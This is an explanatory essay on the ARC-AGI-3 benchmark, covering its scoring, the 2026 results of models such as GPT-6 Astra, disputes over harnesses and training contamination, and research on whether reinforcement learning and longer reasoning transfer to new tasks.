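In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), and later levels combine the rules that the player discovered in earlier ones.

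In a game code-named cd82, one key turns a container and another dips or pours paint. The aim is to reproduce a small picture shown in the top-left corner. A new player has to try the keys and notice what changes, guess that the picture is a target, and then plan how to turn and dip the container so that the paint ends up in the right places. Of the 11 people who tried cd82, eight finished all six levels and two never got past the second.

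The designers wanted to isolate four abilities that the grid puzzles test only partly or not at all: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals without being told them, and planning. A player of the games has to gather the evidence, all of which the puzzles provide in advance.

To make preparation harder, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and most of their rules are different. The designers also checked whether games were too alike. For example, two games probably had too much in common if each took a 100-line program to solve separately but one program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both.

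### How ARC Prize scores the games

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to AI actions to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

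Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and total 15. An agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The overall score is the average over all games.

At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players, and ARC Prize capped each level's score at 1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records two changes on 14 April. The baseline became the median result among people who completed the level. If an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two results. The cap rose to 1.15, so that a very good score on one level could make up for a slightly poor score on another, but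 a game's total still cannot exceed 100%.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that each game was solved by at least two people, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score. The results listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 human attempts at the public games, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48%.

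An online commentator, momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to produce a striking result. The complaint is fair about the 100%, but the gap between roughly 48% and under 1% is still very large, even allowing for the models having faced the harder private games. The models of early 2026 were far worse at these games than ordinary people.

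### Why the models of spring 2026 failed

Of the four models tested at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led after the change in scoring with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. Two newer models also scored below Opus 4.6 in May, GPT-5.5 with 0.43% and Opus 4.7 with 0.18%.

ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by those two models. Its researchers wrote down how to win each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with these solutions, and checked the findings by hand. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped or poured paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

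A second problem was that the models kept mistaking the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about matching key combinations for Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. This fits Chollet's view that a model retrieves the nearest stored routine.

Models could also win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. It kept to that theory in the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but kept considering others.

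These examples convincingly describe what happened, but they are less convincing as evidence of what is wrong with the models. The official test did not show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the researchers analysed separate runs in which they prompted the model to explain itself. OpenAI later blamed a similar failure to learn in its next model on the test software, which it said deleted the model's reasoning after every move. That would make it hard for a model to carry lessons from one level to the next.

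### How much help a harness may give

ARC Prize originally used as little software around the model as possible. It told the model in a short prompt that it was playing a game and should win, and gave it no tools. Chollet argued that ordinary people can play without special preparation, so a general intelligence should not need it either.

Human knowledge built into a harness can certainly raise a model's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results on the public games, most of them reported by the developers themselves. One entry, a harness into which ARC Prize's staff had put as much human knowledge as they could, scored 95.3%. An outside developer reported 63.1% in May 2026, when the best official score was still about half a percent. But memory and tools were not enough by themselves, since another harness that gave a model both memory and the ability to run code scored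 5.2% that month.

ARC Prize's main evidence against harnesses comes from an experiment with one built by a team at Duke University. The harness let Opus 4.6 write Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves. In a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The Decoder described the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar. ARC Prize concluded that success with such a harness does not carry over to unseen games.

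The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize states that researchers built the harnesses for three other games and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time. If so, TR87 was new to them too, and the 97.1% shows that the harness carried over to at least one new game. BP35 was also harder for people to finish. Only two of 14 players completed it, compared with six of 12 for TR87. Even so, ten of those 14 got through at least six of BP35's nine levels, so a score of zero is still very poor.

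ARC Prize also inferred from the TR87 result that the models could read the grids well enough. But a model that can process grids with Python may be using code to make up for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, some of the low scores reflect trouble seeing the game rather than trouble learning its rules.

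The argument intensified in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard. OpenAI examined the test software and found two reasons the model might be struggling to learn. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its moves and short notes. It also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 pictures, though a run can last hundreds of moves.

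OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

Accounts of this gain differ because they use different sets of games. When OpenAI says the score "tripled", it means the rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Official scores come from the semi-private games, which are harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which makes the gain look almost fivefold, and with the official 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Because the games differ, these figures do not show that Sol beat Opus 5.

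Chollet responded by separating two kinds of harness. He still ruled out software designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them and their cost, although he saw "a potential parity issue" when each company's model has different settings. This distinction seems right, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a test of learning that removes this memory from the model partly measures how well it takes notes.

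### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the two features from the July dispute, retained reasoning and compaction. All the scores below are for the semi-private games.

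| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

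The well-known 99.9% is the best of six results, but this hardly matters because the worst was 96.7%. With the Standard harness, reasoning effort made a large difference, and the model oddly did better with effort set to "none" than to "low". At the "none" setting, the model could still do some thinking by writing notes between moves. Runs at that setting were the most expensive with either harness, perhaps because the model took more turns.

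Most of the improvement since the spring must come from the models. Scores without the adapter rose from 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 in July to 62.7% for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the adapter with the near-perfect result, and it did add 37 points to the best score. But Sol had much the same two features in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games.

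Live Science reported two further criticisms, that rival developers have no access to the adapter and that the scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. The first matters for comparing companies, but not for judging what Astra can do. On the second, ARC Prize describes only how the adapter handles memory and mentions no special prompt.

Astra scored 62.7%, probably because it played most games well and made little or no progress in the others. Finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would give the same score, but ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve.

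With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. Because these games were private and unlike the public ones, this result is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that generative models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar situation.

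However, fewer actions do not necessarily mean faster learning, because an action count includes both the moves a player makes to discover the rules and those needed to carry out the plan. Suppose a level takes 20 moves for someone who already knows what to do. A person might explore for 10 moves and then waste another 10 through carelessness, for a total of 40. A model that explores for 18 moves and then plays perfectly needs only 38. The model gets the better score, although it needed more moves to learn the rules.

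The notes Astra wrote while playing provide more direct evidence of learning. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and which cells to click to change them, then listed the changes to make in order. In another, it noted the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely.

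Chollet had argued that language models could not build a new program for a new problem and had to retrieve an old one. Astra's shorthand sets out rules that predict what each action will do, which is close to what he had in mind, though it is not a full programming language. In a separate test with a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because human testers had neither code nor a notepad.

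People are still far cheaper than Astra. Testing Astra with the adapter at high effort cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved.

### Were the games really new to the model?

Keeping a game private stops a developer from memorising its solution, but the developer can still train a model on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could do this for the grid puzzles. A model would write new puzzles and solve them, a program would check the answers, and the company would train the model on the correct reasoning. After millions of rounds, few private puzzles would require the model to adapt much.

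ARC Prize believes that something of this sort has happened, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours in the prompt. The model's reasoning still used ARC's own colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but they cannot say how much it helped. The colour code is weak evidence of anything more, because people have discussed the public puzzles online since 2019.

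Such preparation can give even a small specialist system a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights, which researchers trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers. Training and testing took just over four hours on a single graphics processor. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, close to the 75.7% that o3 scored on the semi-private ones.

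A system that can only solve grid puzzles can therefore match a famous result on ARC-AGI-1, so a high score on that test isn't by itself evidence of general intelligence. The network's creators did some of the generalising themselves by building in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and training it on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles. The same approach reached only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

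Some small systems rely on less preparation. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained in an hour and a half. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, is even smaller. It has 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is given, yet it scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1. That is far below Astra's score, but CompressARC may be closer to what Chollet's formula rewards, because it starts with so little knowledge and experience.

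Specialist systems have a shorter record on ARC-AGI-3. The winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. ARC Prize regarded this more as well-informed search than as understanding. Entrants in the 2026 competition must run their systems offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours. According to ARC Prize, the leader in June was a small open language model that writes and runs Python.

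It therefore matters whether OpenAI trained Astra on games of this kind, but ARC Prize does not address this in its post on the results. Such training would have given Astra a great deal of practice in discovering the rules of small grid games, which Chollet's formula counts as experience. Human testers had presumably played video games before too, but surely far fewer than Astra could have played in training. The scores would still have some value, because Astra would still have had to discover the rules of each private game.

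Critics also argue that if high scores reflected a general ability to learn, more of that ability should have carried over to each new format of the benchmark. Instead, scores fell almost to zero each time. o3 went from 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2, although the second result came from its medium setting. Leading models then scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the grid puzzles were already close to saturation.

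However, part of this pattern comes from the benchmarks' design. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a new version will always start with low scores. Scores have also recovered much faster with each version. Language models took more than four years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about one year on ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3 (25 March to 3 September 2026). Either the models are getting better at handling new formats, or companies are getting quicker at preparing models for them.

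### How ARC Prize and Chollet interpret the result

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. ARC Prize wrote that the model had made "meaningful progress towards generalization" but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its definition to avoid an inconvenient result.

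Chollet reviewed that post before publication, and it is consistent with his remark in the spring, which Semafor reported, that rapid gains would be real progress. In January, he and his colleagues had still described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. Astra has shown efficient adaptation, at least in small games, but not innovation of that kind. The post gives no forecast of when AGI will arrive.

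Chollet's criterion, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Whether Astra meets it depends on whether ARC Prize can produce another such set of tasks. The foundation says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its greater ability to improve itself further. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so a benchmark of these abilities would no longer test whether AI meets Chollet's criterion.

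## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning transfer to new tasks

If OpenAI did train GPT-6 Astra on thousands of small games, the value of its ARC-AGI-3 scores as evidence depends on whether such practice helps with anything else. Models get this kind of practice through reinforcement learning (RL), which also teaches them to use long chains of reasoning well. Several groups have measured how far these skills carry over to new tasks, and their results differ with the model, the task and the number of attempts allowed.

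### How a model learns from checked answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can mark the model's answers. One step of training works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. The checking program gives each solution a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
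4. It adjusts the weights so that the better solutions become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments below, each solution gets a score called its advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is the solution's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts right. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole solution, so training also reinforces any pointless steps in an answer that happened to end well.

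Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training therefore has no direct way to teach a solution that the model never finds.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact-answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers among the programs that can mark a model's work. These programs make mathematics and code convenient subjects, because a computer can mark millions of attempts cheaply and by the same standard. The marking is imperfect, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, but no comparable program can mark a therapy session or a business plan.

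### Sutskever's contest student

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks reinforcement learning gives models narrower skills than their test scores suggest. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it apologises and brings back the first.

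Sutskever said that developers don't have to choose data for pretraining, because they use all of it, but they do have to choose which tasks to include in RL. He had heard that every company has teams producing new training environments, meaning tasks with a way of scoring them. He suspected that these teams, perhaps unintentionally, take inspiration from the evaluations the company wants to look good on.

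Sutskever compared the result to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. When Patel asked what the second student had that the first lacked, Sutskever called it the "it" factor, a term that does not explain the ability.

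Sutskever offered no measurements, and his account of what companies do was partly hearsay. The choice of training tasks alone could also explain much of the gap, since even a good learner who had prepared only for exams might disappoint an employer at first. Patel suggested that developers could either build a wider range of environments or find a way of training in which practice at one task improves performance on others. The first would make more tasks familiar, but only the second would improve generalisation in the critics' sense. Researchers can test how much models already generalise in this sense by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another.

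### Whether training adds solutions or favours old ones

A model may be able to solve a problem without doing so on its first attempt. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model starts with a 10% chance of solving each. After RL, it has a 90% chance on one and no chance on the other.

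| Attempts per problem | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% |

The ordinary score has more than quadrupled, yet the trained model solves fewer problems when it gets many attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared RL-trained models with the models they started from (base models) on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least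 once in 256 attempts fell.

A model given more attempts is also more likely to guess a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the RL-trained model did so for 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

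Training can also make a model lose rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. The trained model keeps using one approach, and if that approach is wrong, further attempts repeat the mistake.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training does expand the range of problems a model can solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the reported expansion was greatest where the starting model was weak.

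*AuXSpec* also contains a clear counterexample to the claim that the base model always catches up. It describes a model trained to write formal specifications, which state exactly what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems after RL, while the model from which RL started solved 85.7%. 33 problems were solved only after RL and one only before it. The gap narrowed with more attempts, though partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

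Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in the same models. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, asked what lies behind gains on a single attempt. Yang compared 20 publicly released RL models with their base models, which had already learned to reason at length, and collected eight answers to each problem. The analysis divides any improvement into three parts:

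- Finishing means reaching an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability means getting the answer right more often when the model finishes.
- Reach means solving problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in the other direction.

Finishing accounted for 82% of the change when the limit was tight, but most of the gain was reliability when the limit was high enough for the base model. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem, and five held up after more attempts or a closer reading.

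One of the 20 was a later release of ProRL. On physics, at the token limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing its answers more often. That result depends on Yang's strict definition of reach, which excludes any problem on which the base model ran out of tokens even once. Counting those problems as unsolved by the base model would raise ProRL's reach to 6.7 points. Yang's models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results may not apply to a company that spends far more on RL.

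The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. Its pass@256 is then about 0.3%, so for practical purposes it can't solve the problem. If RL raises its chance to one in two, pass@256 rises to almost 100%. One researcher could call this a new ability, while another could say that training made an existing solution more likely. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, even if it learns no new strategy.

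A stronger model's solutions can extend the range of problems a model solves more clearly than RL alone. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model almost never solved, gave it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by half a point. The solutions supplied ideas the model lacked, and RL taught it to use them reliably. Yue and colleagues also found that models trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems beyond the base model's range. These results are encouraging for developers, but they don't explain how the strongest model would get beyond its own range.

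### From mathematics to other subjects

If training in one subject made a model's existing abilities more reliable in others, that would still be a kind of generalisation. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. Models trained with RL transferred their gains better than those trained to copy worked solutions.

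To compare the two methods fairly, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's long solutions, while the other was trained only with rewards for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | After copying solutions | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
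| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

After RL on mathematics alone, the model was better at programming and science. The version trained to copy solutions became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. One likely reason is that RL reinforces answers the model already tends to give and therefore changes it less. Huan and colleagues found that the RL model's internal activity and word choices had shifted less.

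Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The base model had only been pretrained, and such models often ramble or answer in the wrong format. The jump from 10.7% to 65.4% in planning is so large that part of it probably came from learning to finish with a clear answer. Copying solutions produced an even larger jump. The gains in medicine and in following instructions, where the base model started higher, were small.

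Transfer also depends on the model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics problems from the same source, one model improved and the other got worse on many other tasks. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming but didn't help on every task.

Cheng and colleagues explain these differences through the approaches that training favours. Scores in another subject rise if those approaches also suit it, and fall if it needs an approach that training has suppressed. They had a language model classify the approaches the Qwen model took on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it.

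In about 13% of its answers, the trained model used an approach that had not appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 solutions used binary search, which finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. Binary search is a textbook method that was surely in the base model's pretraining data. The trained model had learned when to use it, and choosing a suitable method is a large part of solving an unfamiliar problem.

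Yang's comparison also tests transfer, because the 20 models had trained mainly on competition mathematics, with very little physics. For the 16 whose base models usually finished in time, reliability on physics rose in every case, by about 3 points on average. So the mathematics training helped with physics, but only slightly.

Transfer to subjects without clear answers looks weaker. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on checkable problems with training on open-ended chat requests, where a second model scores the replies. RL on chat requests improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. But gains on open-ended tasks required the second model's scores, and training with a checking program soon stopped helping. The experiments used small models, but they are evidence against the idea that training on checkable problems will by itself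 improve work that no program can check.

### Held-out types of problem

A model can also face an unfamiliar problem within the subject it practised. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways in which a mathematics problem can differ from the training problems. The problem can be a harder one of the same type, such as counting rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure after practising on an octagon. It can require combining skills that the model practised separately. Or it can look familiar but need a different method.

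One of the problems that need a different method is the equation

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

In training, the model learned to solve equations by listing the possible fractions and trying each one. That method fails here because no fraction is a solution. But substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is quadratic in t⁵ and easy to solve.

Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on 1,000 problems per experiment. Reinforcement learning helped unevenly with harder versions of familiar problems. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points on familiar problems and 8 on harder ones. When the researchers extended training on common factors to the first four levels of difficulty, accuracy on the fifth stayed at 3%.

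The models had more difficulty combining skills. They learned most of the separate skills well, but usually gained about 6 points or less on problems that needed two of them together. After practising common factors and the roots of polynomials, for example, they were no better at a problem that involved both. They gained more on a few pairs of closely related skills, by up to 15 points.

RL almost never led to a new method, and accuracy on problems that needed one often stayed at zero. In one case, training on conventional matrix problems lowered accuracy on some unconventional ones by 30 points, from the base model's 70%. This roughly fits Sutskever's student analogy, since more drilling made the model rely more on the drilled method.

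Sun and colleagues contrast these failures with the way mathematicians combine skills, and cite Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. That is a very high standard, and they didn't test people who had studied the same 1,000 problems. The models were also small, with 7 billion weights, and their training was narrow. Much larger systems have since made new mathematical discoveries, so these results can't establish what the best systems of 2026 can do. They do show that a model can succeed on the skills it was trained on and still fail when a problem combines them.

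### What more attempts and longer reasoning add

Test-time compute gives a model another way to deal with an unfamiliar problem. The model can try several approaches, and one of them may produce a correct solution that it rarely finds.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. In 100 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of giving the correct answer at least once. If a program can check the answers, the system will nearly always succeed. Without a checker, a common method is to choose the most frequent answer, which here would almost certainly be wrong.

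Sun and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was unreliable at checking its own work. In about 38% of its wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had reached the correct answer and then rejected it. Extra attempts also stopped helping once problems became hard enough. On a task about distributing letters among containers, more attempts brought several leading models of that time close to 100% at the easy levels, but at the sixth level they scored zero even with 32 times as many attempts.

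Researchers disagree about whether a solution found in this way counts as generalisation. Some think it does, because people facing a new problem also try things, notice failures and start again. Chollet, too, counts a search through chains of reasoning as adaptation. If the whole system solves a problem unlike anything in its training data, it seems arbitrary to deny it credit because it needed several attempts.

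The opposing view is that the search makes up for poor generalisation. A program that typed random characters would eventually write any short proof, and a proof checker would recognise it, but nobody would say that the typing program understood mathematics. Much of the success would come from the checker, which people wrote. Toby Ord takes a similar position in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, where he says that longer reasoning works by giving a model more time "rather than by increasing its intelligence".

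The number of attempts helps to decide between these views. If a model needs only 100 attempts to find a correct program among the vast number of possible programs, it must already have ruled out nearly all the others, and doing that on a new problem requires a good deal of generalisation. If it needs billions of attempts, its success is due mostly to the checker and the computing power. The source of the checker matters too, because a model that devises its own test for an unfamiliar problem has done more than one given an answer key.

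### How much RL each further gain requires

In his October 2025 essay on how much computing power RL and longer reasoning require, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising as OpenAI used more computing power for RL. The other shows accuracy rising as the finished model reasoned for longer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that each chart covered roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power.

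Over that range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL improved accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL, compared with 100 times as much reasoning. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

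Ord then estimated how much reasoning and RL would have to increase to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next, which had needed about 100 times as much pretraining. Earlier studies suggested that reasoning would have to increase about 1,000-fold, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, so it would have to increase about a million-fold.

RL was nevertheless cheap to scale up at first, because companies had started with so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% of the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025 and that other companies were close. He expected perhaps one more jump from cheap RL. He concludes in the abstract of *How well does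 reinforcement learning scale?* that most further gains from this approach will require longer and more expensive reasoning.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. Ord took the slopes from a few charts, mostly for competition mathematics, and assumed that other companies' models behave similarly. The million-fold figure also relies on a rough conversion between pretraining and reasoning, so errors in each step multiply. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of their own RL runs and found that the curves predicted later scores better for some training data and subjects than for others. Most importantly, Ord's slopes describe RL as OpenAI practised it at the time. A better training method or better tasks could produce the same improvement with much less computing power.

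The results of 2026 don't settle whether Ord had the slope right, because companies rarely publish how much RL went into each model. They do count against reading his calculation to mean that progress should have nearly stopped without longer reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier with much the same memory features. Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain all of that gain. Better pretraining, more efficient RL or a great deal of practice on similar games could have contributed, and Ord's calculation is compatible with any of these.

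## Learning from few examples and learning after training

Developers can give a model more practice than a person could get in many lifetimes, at the sort of cost Ord estimated. Critics see the need for so much practice as a weakness in itself, because people learn from far less. They also point out that people keep learning all their lives, whereas most models stop when training ends. They add that people learn much of what they know by watching and handling things.

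### What a child hears and what a model reads

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Other estimates are lower. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) assumes 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the fifth birthday. Large language models typically read trillions of words. For a model that reads one trillion, the ratio is

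1,000,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 20,000,

and for a model that reads ten trillion it is 200,000.

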